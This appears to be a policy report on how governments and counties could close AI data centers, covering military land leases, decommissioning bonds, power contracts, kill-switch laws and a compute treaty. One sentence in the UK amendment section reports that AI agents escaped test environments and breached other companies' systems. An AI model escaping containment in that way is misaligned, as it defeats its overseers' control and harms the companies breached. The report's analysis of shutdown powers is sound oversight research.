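New York struggled to close Greenidge partly because its main power over the site was a permit. On federal land, the government also owns the site, which may make a data center easier to close. But a lease can bind the government for decades and give the military its own reasons to keep the data center running. Since 2025, federal agencies have offered AI developers land at about two dozen sites.

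### What agencies have offered and what has started

In a July 2025 executive order on data center permitting, President Trump told the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease land there to private developers, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. The order replaced one by President Biden that had a similar purpose but favored data centers supported by renewable energy, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

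The U.S. Department of Energy chose four of its own sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered 3,101 acres on five bases, two thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Breaking Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reported that the Air Force later invited companies to build on three bases in Alaska. The Army offered land at four installations in January 2026 and at nine in November, including two it had offered before.

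These offers, together with an Energy Department site in Ohio, cover 24 sites in 17 states. Only three projects, in Ohio, Texas and Utah, are known to have a developer.

| Site | State | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth (Energy Department) | Ohio | Groundbreaking on March 20, 2026 |
| Fort Bliss (Army) | Texas | Army conditionally chose Carlyle in March 2026; a magazine reported a lease in December |
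| Dugway Proving Ground (Army) | Utah | Army conditionally chose CyrusOne in March 2026 |
| Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River (Energy Department) | Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina | Department invited proposals in September 2025 |
| Arnold Air Force Base | Tennessee | No company made a proposal by the May 2026 deadline |
| Nine Army bases | Nine states | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

The Ohio project is the furthest along. SB Energy, part of the Japanese company SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt data center on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) describes plans for 10 gigawatts of new generation to power it, including at least 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas. The department says the land is leased, but the Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that coordinates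 permits, says the project also uses private land nearby. The government may be the landlord of only part of the campus.

A groundbreaking is weak evidence that a project will open on time. Intel broke ground on chip factories elsewhere in Ohio in 2022 and said they could open in 2025, but it has since delayed them to 2030 and 2031, according to WYSU (2026).

It is less clear whether the Army has signed a lease for Fort Bliss. In March it said the deal was "not yet final", according to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. In May the Army expected to sign a term sheet, an outline of a deal, and to finish its environmental review by the end of the year. In These Times reported in December that the Army had leased the land to Carlyle, an investment firm. Without confirmation from the Army, that report could be right or could refer to the earlier agreement.

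### How a lease works

In January 2026, the Army offered to lease land for commercial data centers at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway in Utah. Its notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), gave companies about a month to respond. The Army relied on section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the military lease out land that it is not using but has not declared surplus.

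Section 2667 normally limits a lease to five years and requires a clause that lets the government revoke the lease at any time. The head of the Army, Navy or Air Force can waive either rule by finding that this would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The Army's 50-year term depends on such a finding. The Air Force told bidders that its leases could last longer than 50 years if they met a similar test, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*.

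A company first sends the Army a proposal for some or all of the land. The Army can reject every proposal or cancel the process until it signs a lease. Companies had to accept the main lease terms in advance, but the Army and its chosen developers still had to negotiate the financial details. An environmental review follows. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says this review will be complete before any lease begins.

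The company then finances, builds, owns and runs the data center. It also pays rent of at least fair market value, which the Army determines by appraisal. It can pay in cash, in kind, or both. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that payment for the first two projects would be in kind (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would receive part of each data center's computing power for weapons systems and decision-making.

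The Army's share of the computing capacity could be very small, because the legal minimum rent depends on the value of the land, not the computing. If the land would rent for $10 million a year and the company earns $10 billion a year from its computers, the minimum rent would buy the Army one thousandth of the capacity. The Army can negotiate for more, and says it aims to maximize its return.

Companies can sell the remaining capacity to other customers. The Air Force expects its sites to serve mainly commercial users, and it neither requires nor guarantees any use by its own units.

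When the lease ends, the company must decommission the data center and restore the land to its original condition. Most neighbors of a private data center have no right to demand this, but the Army may not be able to enforce its right until 2076, and the company could fail long before then. The notice does not mention a bond to pay for the work, and it leaves early termination and national emergencies to the lease. Section 2667 has no separate rule for emergencies, so if the Army waived the revocation clause, it would need another lease term or another law to take the land back early.

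### What the government gains as landlord

A president generally needs authority from Congress to close a data center on private land. On federal land, an agency might be able to revoke the lease, end it because the company broke its terms, or refuse to renew it. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may also keep regulatory authority and the right to inspect. An inspection could uncover a breach that gives the agency grounds to end the lease.

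Control of electricity may add to these powers. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide which AI company would receive government-controlled electricity at the Ohio site. Cutting off an existing customer is harder than choosing the first one, though, because a customer with a contract could sue.

Under a 50-year lease, the Army's right to refuse renewal is of little use for decades. A company that replaces its computers every five years would go through ten sets before the lease ended. Revoking the lease could close a data center much sooner, but lenders are unlikely to finance an expensive building if the government can take back the land whenever it wants. Developers therefore have a strong reason to ask the Army to waive the revocation clause, even though it would make closure easiest.

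Without that clause, closing a data center early could be very expensive. Suppose a company pays $10 million a year in rent and spends $5 billion on buildings and power equipment that lose value evenly over 50 years. If the government ended the lease after ten years and had to pay for the remaining value, it would owe $4 billion after collecting $100 million in rent. Congress could not necessarily avoid paying by changing the law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking agreements with savings banks after Congress changed the rules for them.

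The claims could be much larger in Ohio. Smith reported that the AI chipmaker Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to help OpenAI lease the campus. The guarantee would give Nvidia a strong reason to oppose closure, and a separate deal to sell up to $350 billion of chips could strengthen that reason.

Putting data centers on federal land also weakens the local governments that have done the most to stop new ones. Local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government, and much of the planning can happen without local officials. El Paso Water told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it had only recently joined discussions about Fort Bliss, where construction and water use would be "entirely on federal property". The Army's notice requires companies to follow applicable state and local laws, but which laws apply on a base can be disputed.

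Putting a data center on federal land shifts authority over it from local to national officials. This may help a president close a site or build one over local objections.

### How a data center might protect a base

A data center on a military base could strengthen the case for keeping the base open. Commissions that reviewed bases for closure considered their military value and how quickly the savings from closing them would exceed the costs, and a data center lease could affect both.

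If closing a base cost $300 million and saved $60 million a year, it would pay for itself in five years. If the base also earned $10 million a year in rent that the government would lose by closing it, the net saving would fall to $50 million a year and the payback would take six years. A lease also makes use of idle land that might otherwise have counted as evidence that the base was larger than it needed to be.

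The power plant may matter more than the rent. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that under the Army's November offer, companies may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but not a data center alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) says developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. A base with its own power supply is more useful in a war or a disaster, and its defenders could make that argument to a commission.

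The plant could also make the data center harder to close. If a base uses 50 megawatts from a one-gigawatt plant and the data center uses the rest, the data center buys 95 percent of the electricity. Closing the data center would leave the plant without its main customer, unless the owner could sell the power to the public grid. The Army might then have to pay much more for its backup supply or find another one. In Ohio, SB Energy has committed to making spare generation available to the grid, so households there could also come to depend on the plant.

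Military use of the computers protects a data center less from closure. If the Army uses only a small share of the capacity, it could probably move its work elsewhere, as federal agencies did when they closed their server rooms. Weapons work or classified work would be harder to move because few other data centers meet the security requirements.

A data center on a military base could keep operating after the base closed if it had a separate entrance, a private owner and its own power. The Air Force plans to move the base fence where it can, so that a data center has its own entrance. The government could also keep collecting rent after the closure, in which case the lease would do little to reduce the savings from closing the base.

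Agencies may have chosen sites partly to protect bases, but the lists of bases don't prove it. Four of the nine sites in the Army's November offer are arsenals or depots, which members of Congress have recently tried to shield from closure. But arsenals and depots also tend to have a lot of spare land, which is enough to explain why the Army offered them. Offering land may not lead to a data center. Companies declined to bid for the land at Arnold Air Force Base, Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*.

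### What members of Congress and residents have said

Representative Veronica Escobar, a Democrat whose district includes El Paso, supports Fort Bliss but has challenged its data center. In a May letter to the Army secretary, Escobar (2026) asked the Army to slow down and to consider moving the site away from homes. The Army had said that locations deeper inside the base could interfere with training. Escobar doubted this because Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island. She also warned that an important computing site beside the base's outer fence could become a target.

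The letter is evidence that representatives won't always defend what the military builds in their districts. Escobar called the base vital to the local economy and, for that reason, worried about the Army losing the community's trust. But she asked for a different location and more information, not for the Army to cancel the project, so her objections might fade if the Army met those requests.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has been much more enthusiastic about the Portsmouth project. In a Statehouse News Bureau interview published by WYSU, he said he had promised never to forget southeast Ohio and that the data center would bring prosperity there, though it had not yet done so.

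The Senate Armed Services Committee has also backed the general policy. Its fiscal 2027 defense bill would order the Pentagon to write a strategy and roadmap for private data centers on bases, according to the committee's summary. The committee also helps decide whether to allow another round of base closures, so its members could eventually have to weigh closing bases against putting data centers on them.

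Residents near the bases have less to gain than people in Loudoun County. Section 2667 lets state and local governments tax a company's interest in leased military land, but Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that building on federal property could exempt a data center from local taxes or complicate them. Rent paid to the Army in computing power doesn't fund local schools. Ralph Carrasco, who lives near Fort Bliss and opposes the project, told In These Times, "we're getting the bulk of the damage, with no compensation for it".

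Opposition extends beyond El Paso. A potential data center site near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska includes part of a military recreation area that local families use. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) described local officials as trying to balance neighbors' concerns with their communities' traditional support for the military. Cook reported that the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands had called for a nationwide pause on data centers on public land.

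This evidence does not show how these communities would respond to a proposal to close a base. Escobar's letter does not mention closure, and Fort Bliss has strong support regardless of any data center. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that leases from the January offer would be the first for data centers on Army installations. Congress has not authorized a round of base closures since 2005, so no commission has had to decide what a commercial AI data center adds to a base's value.

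## Local rules that make owners plan and pay for closure

The Army can make a company clear a data center off a base because the Army owns the land. Counties do not own the sites of private data centers, but they can attach conditions to the permits developers need to build. Some counties now require the owner to plan for closure and provide financial assurance, which is a bond, letter of credit or fund that pays to clear the site if the owner does not.

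Energy projects faced closure rules before data centers did. In 2025 Texas required owners of large grid batteries to remove them at the end of their lives and provide financial security for the work. The state's earlier laws on wind and solar farms inspired this one, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Texas governor Greg Abbott signs law establishing decommissioning procedures for BESS* (2025). In June 2026 the governing board of Warren County, Kentucky, unanimously approved data center rules with a mandatory decommissioning provision, as Baumgardner (2026) reported in *Fiscal Court gives final approval to data center regulations*. That month the chair of Prince William County's board in Virginia also called for a decommissioning policy, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework* (2026).

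### What the county texts require

*Ordinance No. 2025-01* (2025), from Susquehanna County in northeastern Pennsylvania, has been in force since December 29, 2025. The other three texts in the table may still change. Jefferson County, Iowa, marked its text as a draft, and so did Lincoln County, Nebraska, with its *Section 8.22 Data Centers* (2026). The *Data Center Ordinance* (2026) from Mercer County, North Dakota, still has placeholders for references to other sections.

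| | Susquehanna County | Jefferson County | Lincoln County | Mercer County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted | Draft, undated | Draft of August 12, 2026 | Text of July 1, 2026; adoption unconfirmed |
| What triggers removal | End of useful life, presumed after 12 months without use | Abandonment, 12 months without operation, or a revoked permit | 12 months without operation | 12 months without use and no plan to restart |
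| Deadline | 12 months | Start within 90 days, finish within 18 months | 6 months | None stated |
| Cost estimate | By an independent engineer, updated every five years | Prepared or reviewed by an independent professional; security reviewed at least every five years | County may review a new engineer's estimate every five years | No method stated |
| Amount of security | Estimated cost minus salvage, plus 10 percent | Full estimated cost | 125 percent of estimated cost | Left to the county board |
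| Credit for salvage | Yes | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Who can step in | Landowner, then local government | County | County | Not stated |

The salvage credit can greatly reduce the security a county requires. Suppose a site will cost $30 million to clear, and an engineer expects the leftover equipment to sell for $20 million. Susquehanna County would require $11 million of security, Jefferson County $30 million and Lincoln County $37.5 million. If the equipment sells for only $5 million, clearing the site costs a net $25 million, and Susquehanna County's security falls $14 million short.

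An AI data center full of recent chips could have a salvage value far above the cost of clearing the site, and Susquehanna's formula would then require no security. But the owner or its lenders would probably remove the chips before anyone abandoned the building. The county would then have to pay to clear the site without the salvage that was supposed to cover the cost.

The Pennsylvania ordinance requires the owner to provide the security before construction, but the engineer's first estimate is due only after the first year of operation. The county will need an earlier estimate to set the initial amount. The ordinance also treats a power plant that supplies a data center in normal use as a separate project, so the bond may not cover what could be one of the largest structures on the site.

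Some county ordinances require proper closure but no money in advance. *Ordinance 2026-1* (2026), a text from McPherson County, South Dakota, with its adoption lines still blank, requires a removal plan and a cost estimate but no bond. It treats a data center as abandoned after 24 months out of use and makes the landowner liable if the operator does not clear the site. A farmer who leased land to a company that later failed could have to pay the full cost of removal.

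The draft by the Data Center Task Force of Champaign County, Illinois (2026) mentions a decommissioning plan but sets no trigger or deadline and requires no bond. It appears to be adapted from the county's solar farm rules, because it still refers to solar equipment. Unless another part of the zoning ordinance supplies the missing terms, the county would have little to enforce.

### Who decides that a data center should close

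Most of these clauses take effect only after the owner has stopped using the data center. They govern how a closed site is cleared and don't give the county a general power to close a working one. Owners may also be able to avoid triggering the clauses by keeping a few servers running, since the Pennsylvania ordinance presumes that a site has reached the end of its life only after a continuous year without use. The Jefferson County draft makes this harder because it also applies to "any material portion" of a data center.

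That draft also goes furthest toward forcing a closure. The county could revoke a permit if the owner broke the rules, let its insurance or security lapse, or created a substantial threat to public health, safety, property or the environment. The owner would then have to clear the site. An appeal would not automatically suspend the county's decision, but the board or a court could do so. At Greenidge, by contrast, state law let the power plant keep running while its owner challenged the refusal of its permit. The provision on substantial threats is broad, but a county would probably struggle to use it against a dangerous AI model because the rest of the draft deals with local hazards such as noise, fire and water use.

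No one knows how well such clauses will work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) reviewed 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026, and ten agreements between local governments and developers. Several interviewees knew of no data center that had stopped operating or gone through formal decommissioning. The federation concluded that most enforcement provisions were still theoretical. The federal government's closures of its own server rooms offer little evidence of what happens when a county tries to collect on a private company's bond.

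The federation's comparison describes specific closure terms in only two of the ten agreements. St. Louis would require a decommissioning plan once a site had been vacant for more than a year, but by then the owner might not have the money to carry it out. Marysville, Ohio, can recover taxes if operations stop for more than a year.

Some agreements could make later closure rules harder to apply. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances passed after the project's approval do not apply to the developers unless they accept them. Frederick County, Maryland, agreed that any county action restricting the use of the site would automatically breach its agreement. If a county signs such a contract before writing its closure rules, the rules may not cover its largest data center. One local official whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed advised others to "approve a decommissioning plan when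 you approve a data center".

### Saving for closure, as nuclear plants do

Owners of American nuclear plants have long had to set aside money for decommissioning while the plants are running. Illinois, for example, requires a trust that holds the money apart from the owner's other accounts, according to *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development*, an analysis by the law firm Taft. This makes it harder for the owner to spend the money on something else or for other creditors to claim it.

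A fund that grows during operation suits a plant that will probably run for decades, but it gives much less protection if the owner fails early. If a data center will cost $30 million to clear and its owner saves $1.5 million a year for 20 years, the fund will hold only $7.5 million after five years, before investment returns. A $30 million bond would cover the full cost from the first day.

A bond gives the county an insurer's promise instead of money in an account. Taft warns that bonds for very long-lived obligations can be hard to obtain or price, and an insurer may be least willing to renew a bond when the owner is in financial trouble. A county could deal with both problems by requiring a full bond at the start and reducing it as a separate fund grows.

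The Jefferson County draft would also let the board accept a guarantee from the owner's parent company. A guarantee costs the owner less than a bond or a fund, but it could become worthless if the parent failed along with the data center.

### The tax revenue that a bond does not replace

Even a bond that pays for all the demolition leaves a county with most of its financial reasons to oppose closure. Suppose the $30 million site also generates $15 million a year in property tax for the county and would run for ten more years if it stayed open. For simplicity, the table assumes the cleared land would generate no tax.

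| Loss if the data center closes | Amount | Covered by the closure bond |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the site | $30 million, once | Yes |
| Property tax | $15 million a year, $150 million over ten years | No |

The bond covers $30 million of the county's $180 million potential loss, or one sixth. Officials who depend on the revenue, as Loudoun County's do, still have a strong reason to keep the data center open. A closure bond is not meant to replace taxes, though a reserve like Loudoun's could soften the loss for a time.

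Counties would have legal trouble simply requiring a larger bond. Taft notes that permit conditions are easier to defend when they address identifiable effects of a project than when they serve to raise revenue. A bond that covers demolition costs fits that standard well, but one that also covers ten years of future taxes probably does not. A local government that wants protection against losing those taxes may have to negotiate it in a contract.

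The St. Louis agreement comes closest to making an owner pay for closure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it provides for payments to the city if annual tax revenue falls below the projected level. The projection is $432 million over ten years, averaging $43 million a year. The terms may still be under negotiation, and it is uncertain whether the payments would continue after a closure.

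Marysville's agreement lets the city recover up to all of the taxes for the year operations stop and the two years before, with a lien on property securing its claim. Because the agreement exempts each new building from real property tax for 15 years, the clause seems designed mainly to recover taxes the city had given up. It would not replace the taxes a data center would have paid in later years.

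### Power contracts that make leaving expensive

A closure can also leave a utility's other customers paying the stranded cost of power lines and substations. Several states acted in 2026 to prevent this. *DeSantis signs bill aimed at regulating Florida data centers* (Williams, 2026) describes a law requiring Florida's public utilities to make large data centers pay their own service costs. An Oklahoma law protects other customers from the utility and infrastructure costs of large power users, according to *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026).

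The Vermont Legislature's *H.727* (2026), a bill that both chambers passed, would require a data center's power contract to last at least ten years and include a minimum payment based on projected use. The data center would owe that minimum even if it used less power. It would also have to provide collateral, which reduces the risk that it will fail without paying. Other contracts may include an exit fee, a lump sum that a customer pays for leaving early.

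Suppose, ignoring interest, that a utility spends $200 million on equipment for a data center and recovers it through minimum payments of $20 million a year for ten years. If the data center closes after four years, $120 million remains unpaid. Under a contract that requires the minimum payments, the data center's owner owes that money, either in yearly payments or as an exit fee. Otherwise, the utility might spread it over 500,000 other customers, at $240 each.

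The same contract makes the owner less willing to close. Let *R* be the site's yearly revenue, *V* the costs that end when it closes, and *F* the minimum payment for power. On yearly costs alone, the owner gains from closing under these conditions:

*without a minimum payment after closure: R < V + F*

*with a minimum payment after closure: R < V*

If a site earns $100 million a year, has $95 million of avoidable costs and pays $20 million for power equipment, it loses $15 million a year. The owner could avoid that loss by closing, unless a contract requires it to keep paying for the equipment. In that case, closing would lose the owner $20 million a year, so it keeps the site running until the contract ends or business gets worse.

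The contract therefore gives a data center's owner more reason to defend it and gives other customers less. The change for other customers might matter little. In the earlier example of a household that weighed noise against lost tax benefits, a good power contract removes the $100 charge for unused power lines. The household still opposes closure, because it would lose $600 in tax benefits to get rid of a $400 burden.

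Deciding who pays is harder when the government orders the closure. If the owner still owes the exit fee, it will probably add the fee to any claim for compensation. If the contract excuses the owner from paying after a government order, other customers may have to cover the stranded cost, and they would then have a reason to oppose the order.

The length of the contract matters too. If the utility spreads the same $200 million over 30 years, ten years of payments recover only about $67 million. Closing the data center at the end of a ten-year contract would still leave about $133 million for someone else to pay.

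Counties generally cannot set these terms. The Mercer County text expressly leaves power rates to other authorities, but it requires a data center that buys power from a utility to submit the utility's written confirmation that the rates are designed to recover the cost of serving the data center.

### Objections to closure bonds

Taft argues that bonds are harder to justify for data centers than for wind farms or nuclear plants, because a data center is easier to reuse. Once the servers are gone, a building with strong floors, good road access and a large power connection might become a warehouse or light factory. That is a good reason not to require demolition in every case. The Lincoln County draft requires specialized equipment to be removed, but buildings only if they are condemned or uninhabitable. The Mercer County text gives an owner more time if they have a reasonable plan to reuse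 the site. The possibility of reuse lowers the expected cost of closure, but the county still needs protection in case no buyer appears.

Reuse has a drawback for anyone who wants to reduce total computing power, because a rule that preserves the building and its power connection makes it easier to start computing there again, as could happen at Greenidge.

Another problem, Taft points out, is that the date and cost of closing a customized data center are hard to predict, since demolition prices, disposal rules and salvage values can all change. Regular reviews reduce the error but don't remove it. If costs rise 5 percent a year, they will be about 28 percent higher after five years, enough to use up the 25 percent margin in the Lincoln County draft just before the next review. More frequent updates would help, and some states already require them at least every two years for renewable energy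 projects. Uncertainty about the estimate is a weak argument for requiring no security, because the county would then bear the entire risk.

Security costs the owner money even if the county never uses it. A letter of credit reduces how much the owner can borrow, and a cash deposit ties up money the owner could have invested. If a bond costs 2 percent of its value each year, the $37.5 million bond in the earlier example would cost $750,000 a year. That is a twentieth of the $15 million the site pays in property tax, so it would rarely stop a profitable project. It could matter more when two counties offer otherwise similar sites.

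Linn County, Iowa, adopted a data center ordinance in February 2026 that requires a water study and a community fund, according to Nieland (2026), in *Linn County leaders finalize data center ordinance*. In Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval*, county planner Nichols acknowledged that developers might choose places that "ask for less" and hoped more local governments would adopt the same basic requirements.

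A statewide rule would stop counties in the same state from competing for data centers by dropping closure bond requirements, though developers could still go to another state. A bill in the South Carolina General Assembly would provide for decommissioning plans and financial assurance. Michigan's *2026 House Bill 6142* (2026) would go further by making an approved plan, with financial assurance, a condition of utility service. Because a data center needs power to operate, its owner would have to arrange the money for closure before the first server started.

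## Proposals to require that AI infrastructure can be shut down

A closure bond pays to clear a data center after its owner stops using it, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the owner stop. Several laws and proposals would create that power. Most apply to AI systems, but a few would let a minister or president close data centers, and one draft treaty would limit the world's total compute. None offers money to the counties and towns that would lose tax revenue.

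### Switching off AI systems

The Pentagon has had a shutdown rule since February 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI. Under the "governable" principle, engineers must build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A later secretary could change this policy without Congress. It covers the military's own AI, not the commercial data centers planned for its bases.

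The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned a similar idea into law. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

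In the United States, the closest federal equivalent for private companies is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, recommends setting procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" and clearly assigning who may deactivate a system that is not working as intended. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, released in September 2026, instead requires the models themselves to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

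SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models.

Host communities have little reason to resist these rules, because the rules don't affect the buildings or their tax payments. A government may not need a special shutdown law to stop many people from using a model. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the British legislator Chi Onwurah telling the House of Commons that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But stop buttons and access bans work only on copies that a cooperative company controls. If someone steals a model and runs it elsewhere,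 a government may have to find and close the site.

### Emergency powers over data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act might already give American presidents the power to shut down data centers. It lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war order "the closing of any facility or station for wire communication". Congress wrote those words for telephone and telegraph networks. A president could argue that they also cover data centers, which send their results over cables, but a court might disagree. The power would not apply in an emergency unconnected with war.

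British legislators have proposed a more modern power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the security rules for essential services. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed allowing regulations that would let a minister "direct the shutdown" of data centers, or of AI systems they run, in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had 11 co-sponsors from several parties and worked on the text with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

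To order a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network. The failure would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of the order. Operators of AI data centers would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister open and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

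The power covers only AI available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model still in private testing might fall outside it even after breaking into a network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The amendment would give local councils a role in enforcing the rules but no money for it. The minister would publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could help, and councils would have to take it into account. A council might then ask for shutdown equipment before approving a new site. The High Court could order compensation for an operator after officials stepped in to enforce the rules. The text does not mention compensation for an operator that obeyed a shutdown order or for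 a council that lost revenue.

Sobel told the Commons that most British data centers are in Greater London, which elects only 75 of the House's 650 members. Under distributive politics, we would expect a small group of members with a large stake in the data centers to defend them. Yet two of the amendment's 12 backers represented London districts, and one of those districts, Hayes and Harlington, has a cluster of data centers. This is weak evidence of how the two would vote on closing a site in their own district, because backing an amendment that may never pass carries little political risk.

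The Commons debated the amendment on June 16, 2026. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, proposed similar powers, which suggests that the bill reached the Lords without them. The government has focused on understanding incidents. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the minister for AI, announced planning for cases in which AI agents cause serious harm, but no power to shut down a data center. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

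Other government amendments come closer to a shutdown power. Those in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order an organization to stop using a supplier's goods or services that threaten national security. The order could require "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities". It could force a hospital to stop using an AI model, and perhaps a data center to unplug certain machines, but the power targets risky suppliers. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the bill was still in Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Neither version of the shutdown clause was known to have passed.

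The same bill would regulate data centers as essential services, according to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Operators would have a legal duty to protect the service from disruption, but a minister with Sobel's power could still order them to switch it off. The duty and the power are compatible, but the minister would have to judge whether switching off a data center might do more damage than the AI running in it.

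### Limiting total compute by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, released a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Owners would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. No country has signed the treaty.

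The two limits fit together. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the training limit in

*10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds*

or about five years. Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical new data center in 2023 could hold about 16,000 H100s, which would reach the same limit in under two days. Inspectors could therefore tolerate small hidden clusters for a while, but they would need to know about every ordinary data center with AI chips.

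Requiring that AI infrastructure can be shut down looked feasible in 2023, before companies built many more data centers. Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide were large enough to host a major AI cluster. They put about a third of all data centers in the United States, a quarter in Europe and a fifth in China, so an agreement among those three would have covered almost four fifths of the total.

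Distributive politics can also affect treaties. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators could block one if all 100 were present. Those 34 could come from just 17 states with valuable data centers, however few people lived there. A president could instead ask both chambers of Congress to pass an ordinary law. Even if opponents filibustered it, 60 senators could end the debate, compared with the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

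Moving chips into monitored facilities would benefit some counties and hurt others. If 100 counties gave up their chips and ten received them, the ten would gain revenue and have more reason to keep their sites. Their support might help the treaty pass, but any later attempt to close the monitored sites would meet stronger opposition. The draft does not provide for the counties that lose their chips.

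### Laws that protect computing

Montana's Right to Compute Act, by contrast, protects the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Under the act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, has promoted a version for other legislatures.

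Under Montana's law, a county that tried to close a data center would have to convince a court that no milder measure would work. Officials can act against data centers that create nuisances, so a loud or polluting site would be easier to restrict than one whose only problem was a dangerous AI model. The law also requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It binds state and local officials but cannot stop Congress from regulating the same site, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

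| Measure | What it applies to | Status | Provision for host communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "governable" principle | Military AI systems | Policy since 2020 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Law, with this duty starting in December 2027 | None |
| NIST framework | Any organization's AI systems | Voluntary since 2023 | None |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own models | Draft, not yet used in training | None |
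| Sobel's amendment | Data centers and the AI they run | Debated in June 2026, not known to have passed | Guidance for councils, but no money |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and AI chips | Proposal without signatories | None for places that lose chips |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State and local limits on computing | Law since 2025 | Officials may still act against nuisances |

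### A requirement built from the earlier cases

This requirement combines elements of the earlier cases and is not an existing proposal. It assumes that Congress passes a law covering new data centers above a certain size, and that owners accept the terms before they build.

A permanent commission would have the authority to close sites. Congress has refused to authorize another round of military base closures since 2005, but a permanent commission would not need a new vote for each round. It could halt a site for up to 30 days in an emergency, much as Sobel's amendment would allow. For permanent closures, it would publish its criteria, submit its work to an outside audit and send Congress a list. The sites would close unless Congress rejected the whole list, as with military bases. Congress could not give one chamber a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes are unconstitutional.

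Each site would also have a fund to support its host county's budget after a closure. The fund would be separate from the bond that pays for clearing the land. To keep the fund affordable, the county would accept a limit on how much data center revenue it could use for routine spending. It would save any revenue above the limit or use it for one-time costs such as paying off debt.

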